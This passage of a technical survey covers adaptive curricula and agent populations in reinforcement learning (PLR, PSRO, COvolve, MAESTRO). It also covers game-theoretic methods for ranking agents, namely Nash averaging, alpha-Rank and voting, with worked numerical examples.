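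### When the agent's network deteriorates

Even with a sensible generator, training can stall because the agent's network becomes less able to learn. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, looked for this in Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks. The Small version allows up to 7 shapes and 1 joint in a level, and the Large version allows up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. They trained agents with PPO for 2 billion steps, five times per setting, and tracked several properties of the network:

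- the size of its weights and of its gradients
- the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, which is high if the value function puts situations in the right order
- the effective rank of its internal features, which is low if the network represents different situations in much the same way

PLR produced higher returns than domain randomisation, but its networks had larger gradients, more similar features and a weaker correlation between predicted and actual returns. Under PLR, performance fell as the levels became more complex. The weights grew most in the Large version, where the correlation and the effective rank also fell most sharply.

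The levels there also had high positive value loss but low learnability and low solve rates. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that PLR kept prioritizing levels the agent couldn't learn from. This is uncertain, because they list MaxMC as PLR's score in their settings, and if PLR used MaxMC, a high positive value loss doesn't by itself mean a high priority.

To test whether the deterioration could be reduced, they kept the rule for choosing levels and changed how the agent learned. Weight clipping forces the value function's weights back into a fixed range after every update. HL-Gauss has the value function predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of one number, which limits the effect of a single large error. Using both improved solve rates and returns under PLR, SFL and ACCEL without extra experience. In the Large version, clipping alone did about as well as using both.

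The benefit grew with longer training. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended PLR runs on the Small version to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined after the first 2 billion, while the stabilised agent's kept rising. In another test, agents trained on Small levels, then Medium, then Small again, and the stabilised agent kept more of its gains on Medium tasks.

Domain randomisation never responds to the agent, but it also improved with the stabilised agent, so these results don't establish that adaptive curricula cause the deterioration. Part of it comes from long training with PPO in general. PLR, an adaptive curriculum, adds a feedback loop because it calculates its scores from the value function. With the stabilised agent, the same PLR rule produced lower positive value loss scores. The evidence comes from one benchmark and one learning algorithm, and Obando-Ceron and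 colleagues accept that it doesn't identify a single cause.

They recommend that researchers report the condition of the agent's network as well as the agent's return, compare methods over longer runs, and distinguish the rule for choosing levels from the levels it selects for a particular agent. They also suggest retesting older methods with stabilised agents, since the network may have caused some of the failures that seemed to come from the curriculum.

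A flat return curve can mean that the game has settled, that the generator and agent are cycling through strategies, or that the agent's network has stopped learning. Freezing the mixture of levels would help tell these apart. If the agent then improves with more training, the changing levels had been holding it back. If it doesn't improve but a new network trained on the same levels outperforms it, the old network has probably lost some of its ability to learn. If the new network does no better either, the agent may be near a best response to that mixture, and the next step is to search for levels with higher regret.

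## Keeping populations of policies and levels

Training can cycle around an equilibrium instead of converging to it, so finding the average behaviour requires storing old policies. Storing them also guards against forgetting, in which an agent can no longer solve levels it once could.

### Why the latest policy forgets

Suppose an agent learns to cross open rooms, and the generator then produces only mazes with locked doors. Each update changes weights that the network also uses in open rooms, and the old skill is no longer rewarded. After enough updates, the agent may do badly in open rooms again. This decline would not appear in its training returns, because the training levels no longer include open rooms.

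Forgetting also happens in games between agents. In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of its current policy. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such an agent may forget how to play against its earlier versions and so go round in cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again.

Replaying old levels during training, as PLR and ACCEL do, is one remedy for forgetting. However, a single network still has to handle every level and relearn whatever it has lost. A population of policies keeps the old networks with their weights frozen, so they can't forget anything, but this requires choosing how often to use each policy.

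### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method for building such a population, called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response to a given opponent. The method was designed for games between agents:

1. Give each player one policy, which acts at random.
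2. Fill in the payoff matrix by playing every stored policy of one player against every stored policy of the other.
3. Use the matrix to compute a mixture over each player's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player against the other player's mixture, drawing one opponent from it at the start of each episode.
5. Add the new policies to the store and return to step 2.

The opponents do not change during step 4, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the new policy.

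In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so each player adds it. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is for both to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the players have all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further response can improve on it. The cycle from the previous example stops because the players keep their old moves.

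The mixture in step 3 determines how the method behaves. If all the weight goes to the latest policy, each player responds only to the other's latest policy, and the cycle returns. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the matrix as the mixture gives the double oracle algorithm, which is certain to reach an equilibrium of the full game if the game is finite and every best response is exact. It may have to add every strategy first, as it did in this example.

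The guarantee doesn't apply to deep reinforcement learning, because training a neural network gives only an approximate best response and there are far too many possible networks to add them all.

### Projected replicator dynamics

An equilibrium mixture may give zero weight to many stored policies, so the new policy never faces them during training. Lanctot and colleagues point out that such a policy may be unprepared for situations that no equilibrium strategy leads to. They therefore wanted a mixture that favours strong policies but always includes the others.

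Their projected replicator dynamics apply the two-population replicator equation to the players' mixtures, with each policy's fitness equal to its average payoff against the other player's mixture. After each small step, the algorithm checks that every share is at least

γ/(K + 1)

where K + 1 is the number of policies in the mixture and γ sets how much of the play is reserved for exploration. If a share is too low, the algorithm replaces the whole mixture with the nearest one that respects the minimum.

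With three policies and γ = 0.3, the minimum share is 0.1. Suppose a replicator step produces shares of 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04. The algorithm raises the last share to 0.10 and takes 0.03 from each of the other two, which gives 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10.

With the minimum, an old policy can regain its share quickly if the opponents change and make it useful again, whereas a very rare policy recovers slowly under the plain equation. This is a direct use of evolutionary game theory, because the equation calculates the shares of whole policies during training.

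Keeping weak policies limits how often the mixture can succeed. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, each has a share of at least 4%. If nine of them are obsolete and always fail, they take up at least 36% of the episodes, so the mixture can't succeed more than 64% of the time. A minimum share makes more sense for choosing training partners than for choosing what to deploy.

### Tests in laser tag and poker

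Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents overfit to the opponents they trained with. They trained pairs of agents several times with different random seeds and matched agents from different runs. In their version of laser tag, an agent gets a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The table gives the percentage fall in the two players' combined reward when the players came from different runs.

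| Map | Ordinary separate learners | Population mixture | Newest policy in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The ordinary learners' training differed only in the random seed, yet they lost between a third and almost three quarters of their reward with an unfamiliar partner. Training against a population greatly reduced this loss. Most of the benefit remained when only the newest policy played, and on the third map it did slightly better than the mixture. Training against varied opponents can therefore make a single policy more robust, even if the user discards the other policies afterwards.

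These figures come from Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, a faster approximation of PSRO that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all in parallel. Two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, had almost no loss to reduce, presumably because they required little coordination.

Lanctot and colleagues also used Leduc poker, a small six-card game in which they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would gain. The parallel method came closest to equilibrium when it used projected replicator dynamics with γ = 0.4, but γ = 0.1 was best for beating fixed opponents.

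Lanctot and colleagues also compared both population methods with neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to reproduce the average of its own past behaviour. The population methods improved faster at first and won more against fixed opponents, but fictitious self-play eventually became harder to exploit. They suggest this is because fictitious self-play learns how to mix actions at each decision, whereas PSRO chooses a whole policy at the start of a game and follows it.

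### COvolve: levels as the second player

PSRO does not require the second player to be an agent. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, replaced it with a designer of levels, so each column of the matrix is a level and each entry is a policy's success rate there. Language models write both the levels and the policies as Python programs. Starting from a simple level, the system repeats four steps:

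1. Ask a language model for several modified versions of an existing policy, test them on the newest level, and keep the best.
2. Run every stored policy on every stored level for 100 episodes to fill in the matrix.
3. Compute the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst stored level.
4. Ask a language model for several modified versions of the newest level, and keep the one on which the mixture does worst.

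If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i on level j, the weights in step 3 are

p* = arg max_p min_j Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ

This mixture is the policy player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. COvolve computes it directly with linear programming, so it doesn't need the replicator equation. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and uses it until the episode ends.

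The following success rates are invented.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2, the latest | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Policy 1 with probability 3/11, otherwise policy 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Policy 2 has partly forgotten level 1. The equilibrium mixture uses policy 1 often enough to raise the lowest success rate from 0.60 to 0.71. The equal mixture uses policy 1 too often and does worse by this measure than policy 2 alone. However, the equilibrium mixture has a lower average success rate over the two levels than policy 2 (0.71 versus 0.75).

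The mixture also affects which level comes next. Suppose the language model proposes two candidates. Policy 1 always solves the first and policy 2 never does. On the second, policy 1 never succeeds and policy 2 succeeds 20% of the time. A designer that tested only the latest policy, policy 2, would choose the first candidate, even though policy 1 already solves it. Against the mixture, the first candidate has a success rate of 0.27 and the second has 0.15, so COvolve chooses the second and has to develop a new skill.

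Unlike PSRO, which trains each new policy against a mixture of everything the other player has stored, COvolve selects each new policy only for its success on the newest level. This selection doesn't reward success on earlier levels, so its mixture of policies has to make up for any forgetting afterwards.

### How the mixture compared with simpler choices

Sygkounas and colleagues used three kinds of environment: MiniGrid mazes with keys and locked doors, a two-dimensional arena where a disc has to pass between obstacles, and CARLA, a driving simulator with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars. They compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies.

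The latest policy tended to lose performance on earlier levels created during training, while the equilibrium mixture maintained it. The amount of forgetting varied. A mixture adds little when one policy does well on every level, and in the main MiniGrid run the latest policy was the best single policy on average over all the stored levels. The same was true of the arena in a second run.

They also tested the maze and driving agents on environments not used in training. The table gives mean scores over two runs of 100 episodes each.

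| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| MiniGrid, door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| MiniGrid, locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CARLA, Town02 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The latest policy and the equilibrium mixture both had perfect scores on the MiniGrid tests, so these tests don't distinguish between them. The tests need at most one key, whereas the levels created during training often required several keys in the right order. The equilibrium mixture did better only on Town02, which has sharper turns and more intersections than Town01, the map used in training. The difference of 0.09 is weak evidence, because there were only two runs and the standard deviations were 0.05 for the mixture and 0.09 for the latest policy.

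The equal mixture probably did poorly because early policies, written for simple levels, kept the same share as later ones. Storing old policies is therefore not enough, and how they are weighted can matter more than the size of the population.

The comparison doesn't include the most obvious alternative, a single policy selected for success on all the stored levels. PLR and ACCEL do something similar by replaying old levels. Without testing this alternative, we can't tell whether preventing forgetting requires a population of policies or only a population of levels.

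### Programs, solvability and the worst case

COvolve's policies are programs that do not learn by reinforcement learning. The best one for MiniGrid plans a route with the A* search algorithm, taking into account the agent's direction, the key it holds and which doors are open, and replans after every move. It receives the whole grid as input, so a correct search can work in a new maze without relying on learned behavior.

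Sygkounas and colleagues also trained standard reinforcement learning agents on some of the levels. In MiniGrid, PPO solved 12% of episodes on the first level and none on two later ones. QR-DQN, a relative of DQN, solved 68.5% on the first level and also failed on the later ones. This comparison favours the programs because the language model's instructions explained what each number in the grid meant and how to use keys and doors, whereas the learning agents had to work this out from a reward they received only at the goal. The baselines also didn't include an environment design method such as PLR. COvolve's results therefore don't establish that the same procedure would make a neural network robust.

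The language model did benefit from a gradual sequence of levels. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked it to improve a policy directly for the hardest level, without the intermediate ones, it failed in all three domains. The main experiments used GPT-5.2. A single run with the weaker GPT-4.1 produced simpler levels and policies, but the equilibrium mixture still outperformed the latest policy.

The designer in COvolve is a minimax adversary, so on its own it would favour sealed mazes. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent that with handwritten checks. In MiniGrid, a search confirms that the agent can reach the goal with the available keys, and in the arena, another search confirms that the gaps are wide enough for the disc.

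If some policy can solve every permitted level with certainty, the regret on each level is 1 minus the success rate. The level with the lowest success rate then also has the highest regret, so the checks serve the same purpose as regret in PAIRED. The two targets differ when chance makes some episodes impossible. Suppose the best driver succeeds 40% of the time on a street full of erratic pedestrians, and the mixture succeeds 35% of the time. On another street, the best driver always succeeds and the mixture succeeds 60% of the time. COvolve would choose the first street, where the regret is 0.05, over the second, where it is 0.40.

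Each new domain also needs its own checks, which are harder to write for traffic than for a grid. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using minimax regret in future work.

### MAESTRO: choosing the level and the opponent together

In competitive games, choosing the level and the opponent separately can miss the pair with the highest regret, because some opponents are hard to beat only on certain levels. For example, an opponent that charges straight at the agent may be hardest to beat in an empty room, where the agent cannot hide, while a defensive opponent may be hardest in winding corridors.

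Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented table of the student's regret.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

The highest regret in the table is 0.6, for opponent A on level 1. Level 3 has the highest average regret among the levels and opponent C has the highest among the opponents, but the regret for that pair is only 0.4. Opponent A's average is unremarkable because regret against it is low on levels 2 and 4.

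MAESTRO stores frozen copies of the student as opponents and gives each one its own buffer of levels:

1. Choose an opponent, strongly favouring the one whose buffer contains the level with the highest estimated regret.
2. Run robust PLR with that opponent and its buffer, replaying a stored level half the time.
3. After a fixed number of updates, freeze a copy of the student and add it as a new opponent with an empty buffer.

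Every opponent keeps a minimum probability of λ/N, where N is the number of opponents. With ten opponents and λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the favourite has a probability of 91% and each of the others has 1%. This resembles the minimum share in projected replicator dynamics, but MAESTRO chooses the favourite directly by regret instead of using the replicator equation.

The frozen opponents also make the regret scores more reliable. In self-play, the regret recorded for a level soon becomes inaccurate because both the student and its opponent keep changing, whereas in MAESTRO only the student changes. The student is still a single network that could forget how to beat old opponents, but it keeps training against them.

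Samvelyan and colleagues extend the minimax regret guarantee to this setting. At equilibrium, the student's policy is a best response to a mixture of level and opponent pairs that maximises the student's regret. The opponents can specialise in the levels they appear on, so the theorem treats them as if they knew the level in advance. If the student can also see the whole level, the student and its opponent are in a Nash equilibrium on every level in the mixture. Like PAIRED's theorem, this assumes that training reaches equilibrium, and the paper leaves open the conditions under which it would.

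### MAESTRO's results in two games

The experiments used another version of laser tag, in which one hit ends the game, and a racing game for two cars. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six alternatives. Each alternative chose levels by either domain randomisation or robust PLR, and chose the opponent in one of three ways: the student's current policy, a random earlier copy, or an earlier copy that the student finds hard to beat.

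In laser tag, ten agents per method trained on random grids and then played one another on 13 hand-designed levels. The self-play methods led early because they updated their policies more often, but MAESTRO had the highest average return at the end of training. In the racing game, with five agents per method, MAESTRO beat each alternative over 21 Formula One tracks and spent less time off the road.

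Samvelyan and colleagues also trained specialists on a single test level each, with the same number of updates as MAESTRO. On four laser tag levels and three racing tracks, MAESTRO's agents beat the specialists on average, even though they had never seen them before. Knowing the level evidently didn't compensate for narrower training. The result fits the laser tag experiments of Lanctot and colleagues, where agents lost much of their reward with an unfamiliar partner, even on a map they had trained on.

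In laser tag, versions of MAESTRO that differed only in choosing opponents at random, or by how often they beat the student, learned more slowly and were less robust. Early in training, MAESTRO favoured larger grids, then moved to smaller ones with many walls once the opponents had improved. The two agents meet sooner in a small grid, so the student gets more practice at fighting as well as at finding its way.

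The test opponents all came from the seven methods in the comparison, which trained similar networks with PPO. The results show that MAESTRO's agents can beat unfamiliar opponents of this kind, but not how they would cope with a human player or an opponent trained specifically to exploit them. MAESTRO estimated regret with MaxMC in laser tag and positive value loss in racing, so its regret estimates have the same errors as those scores.

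### What the matrix costs and what it leaves out

A complete payoff matrix is practical to compute when the population is small. With ten policies, ten levels and 100 episodes per pair, COvolve needs 10,000 episodes to fill the matrix. Because the policies are frozen and the levels are fixed, existing entries stay valid, and adding one of each requires only 21 new entries, or 2,100 episodes. The matrix can also be used to rank the policies.

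Testing takes many more episodes at the scale of ordinary environment design. Ten policies on a buffer of 8,000 levels would need 8 million episodes at the same precision. Even then, each success rate would have a standard error of up to 0.05. Adding players multiplies the number of entries, because n players with K policies each have Kⁿ combinations. Two agents with ten policies each and 1,000 possible levels would need 100,000 entries.

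Deep Cognitive Hierarchies avoids storing the table by updating each mixture from running averages as the agents play. Its policies train against slightly outdated copies of one another, which may explain why the method stopped improving sooner in poker. MAESTRO estimates regret only for the pairs it samples and keeps the highest-scoring levels for each opponent. This requires much less play, but the buffers miss any dangerous pair that is never sampled.

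Even a perfectly measured matrix covers only the policies and levels in it. In the COvolve example, the mixture guarantees a success rate of 0.71 on the first two levels. On the third level, policy 1 always fails and policy 2 succeeds 20% of the time, so the guarantee drops to at most 0.20 until the system finds a better policy. The lowest success rate on stored levels is therefore an upper limit on the true worst case, and can be far above it.

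Comparing the mixture's success on stored and new levels gives some indication of how optimistic the stored-level score is. If the mixture succeeds 71% of the time on its worst stored level but only 15% on a new one, the population is clearly incomplete. If repeated searches find no level below 71%, that figure is a more credible estimate of the worst case, though how credible depends on the search. COvolve tests a handful of changes to the newest level, so it could miss a weakness that a different change to a much older level would expose. MAESTRO's opponents are all earlier versions of the student, so they may never use a tactic that the student didn't discover.

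## Ranking agents against a set of tests

To rank the agents in a payoff matrix, most researchers average each agent's scores, so the ranking depends on the choice of tests. Others have proposed Nash averaging (from classical game theory), α-Rank (from evolutionary game theory), and methods based on voting.

### How copies of a test change the average

Suppose two agents take two tests. The scores below are invented.

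| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Average with two more copies of test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.725 |

Agent A leads on the original tests, but agent B leads once copies of some tests are added, although neither agent has changed. Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but two mazes that look different may require the same skill. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tests. Adding a slight variant of the third test changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

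The same thing happens when the tests are opponents. Elo, the system used in chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Suppose three agents play like rock, paper and scissors, except that the favoured agent wins only 90% of the time. All three have equal ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of paper raises scissors' rating by 63 points and lowers rock's by 63. Elo then predicts that scissors will beat rock about two thirds of the time, although rock wins 90% of their games.

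If the tests are a random sample of the conditions an agent will meet, repeated tests show which conditions are common, and the average score measures typical performance. In a collection assembled by hand, the number of similar tests may only show which ones were easy to build.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging replaces the equal weights on the tests with weights chosen by an adversary. One player picks a mixture of agents to maximise the expected score, and the adversary picks a mixture of tests to minimise it. An agent's rating is its average score under the adversary's equilibrium weights.

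If the adversary gives test 1 a weight of w and test 2 a weight of 1 − w, agent A scores 0.4 + 0.6w and agent B scores 0.8 − 0.3w. The adversary minimizes the higher score by making the two equal, at w = 4/9. Test 2 then has a weight of 5/9, and both agents score 2/3. If two more copies of test 2 are added, the adversary can divide the 5/9 among the three versions, and both agents still score 2/3.

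The result is a tie, which is common in Nash averaging. Every agent with a positive share in the equilibrium mixture gets the same rating, so the method identifies a leading group but doesn't rank the agents within it.

A game can have several equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weights most evenly, and present a theorem that adding copies of agents or tests does not change the result. Their proof shows that copying leaves the set of equilibria unchanged once the weights of the copies are added together. The proof does not cover the choice among these equilibria, and copying sometimes changes which one has the highest entropy.

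For example, suppose we add an agent C that scores 0.9 on both tests. C comes first, and the adversary can hold the best score to 0.9 by putting any weight up to 5/6 on test 1. The most even of these choices is one half on each test, which puts A ahead of B by 0.70 to 0.65. After we add the two copies, the most even choice is a quarter on each of the four tests, which puts B ahead by 0.725 to 0.55. The copies can't change C's first place, but they reverse the order of A and B, as they did with the plain average.

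### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks agents by how long each would dominate an evolving population. For games in which agents play one another, it works as follows:

1. Fill in the payoff matrix by playing every agent against every other.
2. Imagine a population of m individuals that all use the same agent.
3. Introduce one mutant that uses a different agent. Individuals then copy one another, and are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs.
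4. Calculate the probability that the mutant's agent takes over the whole population. Mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears.
5. Treat each agent as a state, and use these probabilities to calculate how often the population moves from one state to another. This gives a Markov chain.
6. Rank the agents by the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run.

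Let Δ be the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the individuals it is trying to replace. The probability that the mutant takes over is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. The parameter α controls how strongly payoffs affect copying. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, so that Δ is 2 for a paper player among rock players. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the paper player takes over with probability 0.18, nine times the rate for equal payoffs. A scissors player takes over a population of rock players about once in 100,000 attempts. The population therefore moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending a third of its time in each state, and α-Rank reports a three-way tie.

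Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking stops changing. At that point almost any advantage is enough for a mutant to take over, so the size of the advantage no longer matters. They illustrate this with a biased version of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibrium is to play rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. One set of payoffs with this equilibrium has paper beating rock by 0.5, rock beating scissors by 1 and scissors beating paper by 0.1. With these payoffs and 50 individuals, the population spends 67% of its time on paper when α = 1, because scissors has only a small advantage over it. When α = 100, the population spends a third of its time on each strategy.

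"α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" gives three reasons for preferring α-Rank to Nash equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium is intractable for games in general, a game may have many equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them, and evolving populations often cycle without reaching any of them. α-Rank always gives a single ranking, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of strategies. The first two reasons matter less in a two-player zero-sum game, such as agents against an adversary who picks tests, because linear programming solves these games quickly and all equilibria of such a game give the same value. The third reason matters if the aim is to describe how a population would evolve, but a tester usually wants to know which agent to trust.

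The methods can also produce the same leaders but differ on the rest. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) ranked ten teams in simulated football using Nash averaging, which gave weight to three of them. α-Rank put the same three at the top but also gave weight to three more. In chess, Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked 56 snapshots taken during the training of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. The last snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, but one taken 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

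With more than one population, α-Rank ranks combinations of strategies. In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros (2025) train a separate policy for each style of play, then use α-Rank to rank combinations of these policies for agents that must colour a graph together.

A tester can also use one population for the agents and another for the tests, with tests spreading when agents score badly on them. In the table with agents A and B, the populations cycle from A on test 1 to A on test 2, B on test 2, B on test 1, and back to A on test 1. At high α they spend equal time in each of the four states, so A and B tie.

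Duplicating a test breaks this tie. With three versions of test 2, the state with A on test 1 has three ways out instead of one, so it lasts a third as long. A's share of the time falls from 50% to 40%, and B ranks first. α-Rank handles cycles well but does not solve the problem of duplicated tests.

### The Atari games

Atari games are a standard test of general game-playing agents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents, including one human player, on 54 games. Some programs appeared more than once because the scores came from several papers. Since the games use very different scoring scales, the researchers rescaled each game's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.

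Five of the 54 games received all the weight. On four of those five, the average rescaled score was below 0.17, so most agents were far behind the best one. The human tied for first with four programs, at 0.354, although the human's plain average of 0.470 was well below the highest, 0.755. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that programs had seemed better than humans because the benchmark contained too many games that suited programs.

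*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with eight programs, then added a human and an agent that acts at random. The next table shows how much the choice of agents affected the weights.

| Agents in the table | Games with any weight | Tied for first |
|---|---|---|
| 20, from Balduzzi and colleagues | Double Dunk 32%, Centipede 29%, Private Eye 22%, Asterix 13%, Montezuma's Revenge about 5% | The human and four programs |
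| 8 programs | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | A3C, distributional DQN, Rainbow, duelling DQN |
| The same 8, a human and a random agent | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% | A3C, distributional DQN, Rainbow, the human |

Adding two agents to the original eight agents replaced three of the four games. Duelling DQN also lost first place, although its scores had not changed.

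Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank on board games, football and poker, but not on Atari. The method's structure implies that it would spread the weight over more games than Nash averaging does. Suppose the scores are rescaled as before and no agent is best at every game. The agent population can always move to the agent that is best at the current game, where that agent scores 1. The test population can then move to any game on which this agent scores less than 1. The populations can therefore keep returning to every game, so every game has some weight, though the weights may be very uneven.

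### Treating each test as a voter

Lanctot and colleagues propose an alternative from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They treat each test as a voter that ranks the agents by score, and they combine these rankings with a voting rule. The method uses only the order of the agents on each test, so scores from different games don't need to be on the same scale.

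All nine voting rules tried on the eight Atari agents ranked Rainbow first. Rainbow was also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beat each other agent on more games than it lost. Only A3C's relative position depended on the rule, ranging from second to fifth. Adding the human and the random agent left the order of the original eight almost unchanged. On this table, voting was therefore more stable than Nash averaging and used all 54 games.

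The rule they favour, maximal lotteries, also uses a Nash equilibrium. It first builds a table of margins, which records for each pair of agents the number of tests on which the first beats the second minus the number on which it loses. The rule then finds an equilibrium mixture of agents for this table. Near-copies of an agent do not affect how the rule treats the others. No adversary chooses among the tests, so they keep the weights the evaluator gives them.

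For the same reason, voting doesn't protect against copies of tests. Agents A and B tie on the original two tests, with one vote each, but B wins by three votes to one after the copies are added. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because it lets an evaluator give an important test more weight by repeating it. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), however, argues that protection against copied agents is not enough for open-ended evaluation like that on the LMSYS site, which compares language models on users' prompts, because the prompts can be redundant too.

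Voting also ignores how much agents' scores differ on each level. Suppose one agent scores 0.90 on every level, while another scores 0.95 on 60% of levels and 0 on the rest. The second agent wins the vote by 60 to 40. Nash averaging ranks the first agent higher because the adversary shifts weight to the levels where the second one fails. Voting is therefore a poor way to rank agents by robustness when rare but serious failures matter.

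### Weights that rest on a few tests

The adversary that exposes such failures can also put all the weight on an unhelpful test. If the table of raw scores includes a sealed maze, the adversary chooses only that maze, as in minimax training, and all the agents tie at 0. Because a single impossible test can hide every difference between the agents, Balduzzi and colleagues go too far when they write that including every available test does no harm apart from the extra computation.

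Rescaling the scores on each test to run from 0 to 1 avoids some of these failures. Lanctot and colleagues point out that with raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to Skiing because its scores are large negative numbers. After rescaling, the best agent on each test has a score of 1, so an agent's shortfall from 1 is its regret relative to the best agent in the table, divided by the range of scores on that test. Nash averaging then becomes a minimax regret calculation over the listed agents and tests. However, dividing by the range also magnifies small differences. If every agent scores between 0.50 and 0.52 on a test, rescaling stretches those scores to run from 0 to 1, and the adversary may give the test a lot of weight because of differences that don't matter.

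The method can also hide a clear leader. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, where GPT-4 came first on every task but one. The adversary gave that task most of the weight, which left GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The tie correctly shows that GPT-4 was not best at everything, but it would mislead someone choosing a model for all eight.

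Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging depends on the agents provided, takes control away from the user and is most likely to work well with a diverse set of agents and tests. If all the agents share a weakness, rescaled scores won't reveal it, just as PAIRED's regret estimate misses a weakness that both its agents share.

### Noisy results

Each entry in the matrix is an estimate from a limited number of episodes, and small errors can change a ranking abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents tie at equilibrium until a tiny change in the results gives the first agent all the weight. The second agent's rating then drops from a tie for first to a level that corresponds to winning only 18% of its games against the leader. The continuity theorem guarantees only that the old mixture remains close to unbeatable, not that the ratings stay close to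 their old values.

α-Rank at high α has a similar weakness. Since it depends only on which of two payoffs is higher, an error that reverses a close comparison also reverses a move in the Markov chain. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculate how much testing is enough to prevent this. If payoffs lie between −M and M and every pair that α-Rank compares differs by at least Δ, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ when each combination of strategies is played more than

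8M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

times. Here |S| is the number of combinations and K the number of populations. For ten agents and ten tests scored by success rate, with a smallest difference of 0.1 and 90% confidence, this comes to about 1,660 episodes per pair, or 166,000 in total. A smallest difference of 0.01 would require a hundred times as many.

The formula is conservative and requires the smallest difference between payoffs, which a tester rarely knows in advance. Rowland and colleagues therefore also propose an adaptive method, which keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and stops testing a pair once their intervals no longer overlap. The method excludes exact ties, because no amount of sampling can rank two equal payoffs. This is a problem in practice, because an agent has the same true success rate on two copies of a test, and on any two levels it always solves.

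Rowland and colleagues also show how to account for uncertainty in the payoffs when ranking strategies. They find the highest and lowest score each strategy could receive if the payoffs lie within their confidence intervals. A tester can then report when two agents can't be separated, which a ranking alone would not show.

### Game-theoretic ratings since 2025

Later work has focused on the problem of copies. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating that copies do not affect and that works for any number of players, even when their interests are not opposed. The rating uses coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play that no player would gain by abandoning in advance for a single fixed strategy. According to "Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models", this approach avoids having to choose between equilibria, so it doesn't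 need the entropy rule that caused trouble when agent C was added to the table.

The extension to more players is useful when a test involves several agents, or when the test writers want something other than low scores. The rating still covers only the agents and tests in the table. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares methods for ranking agents from sampled results, and still includes Elo and voting alongside Nash averaging. For a claim about robustness, a tester could report the plain average, the worst score and the Nash average with its weights, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on a handful of tests.

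## Searching a trained agent for failures

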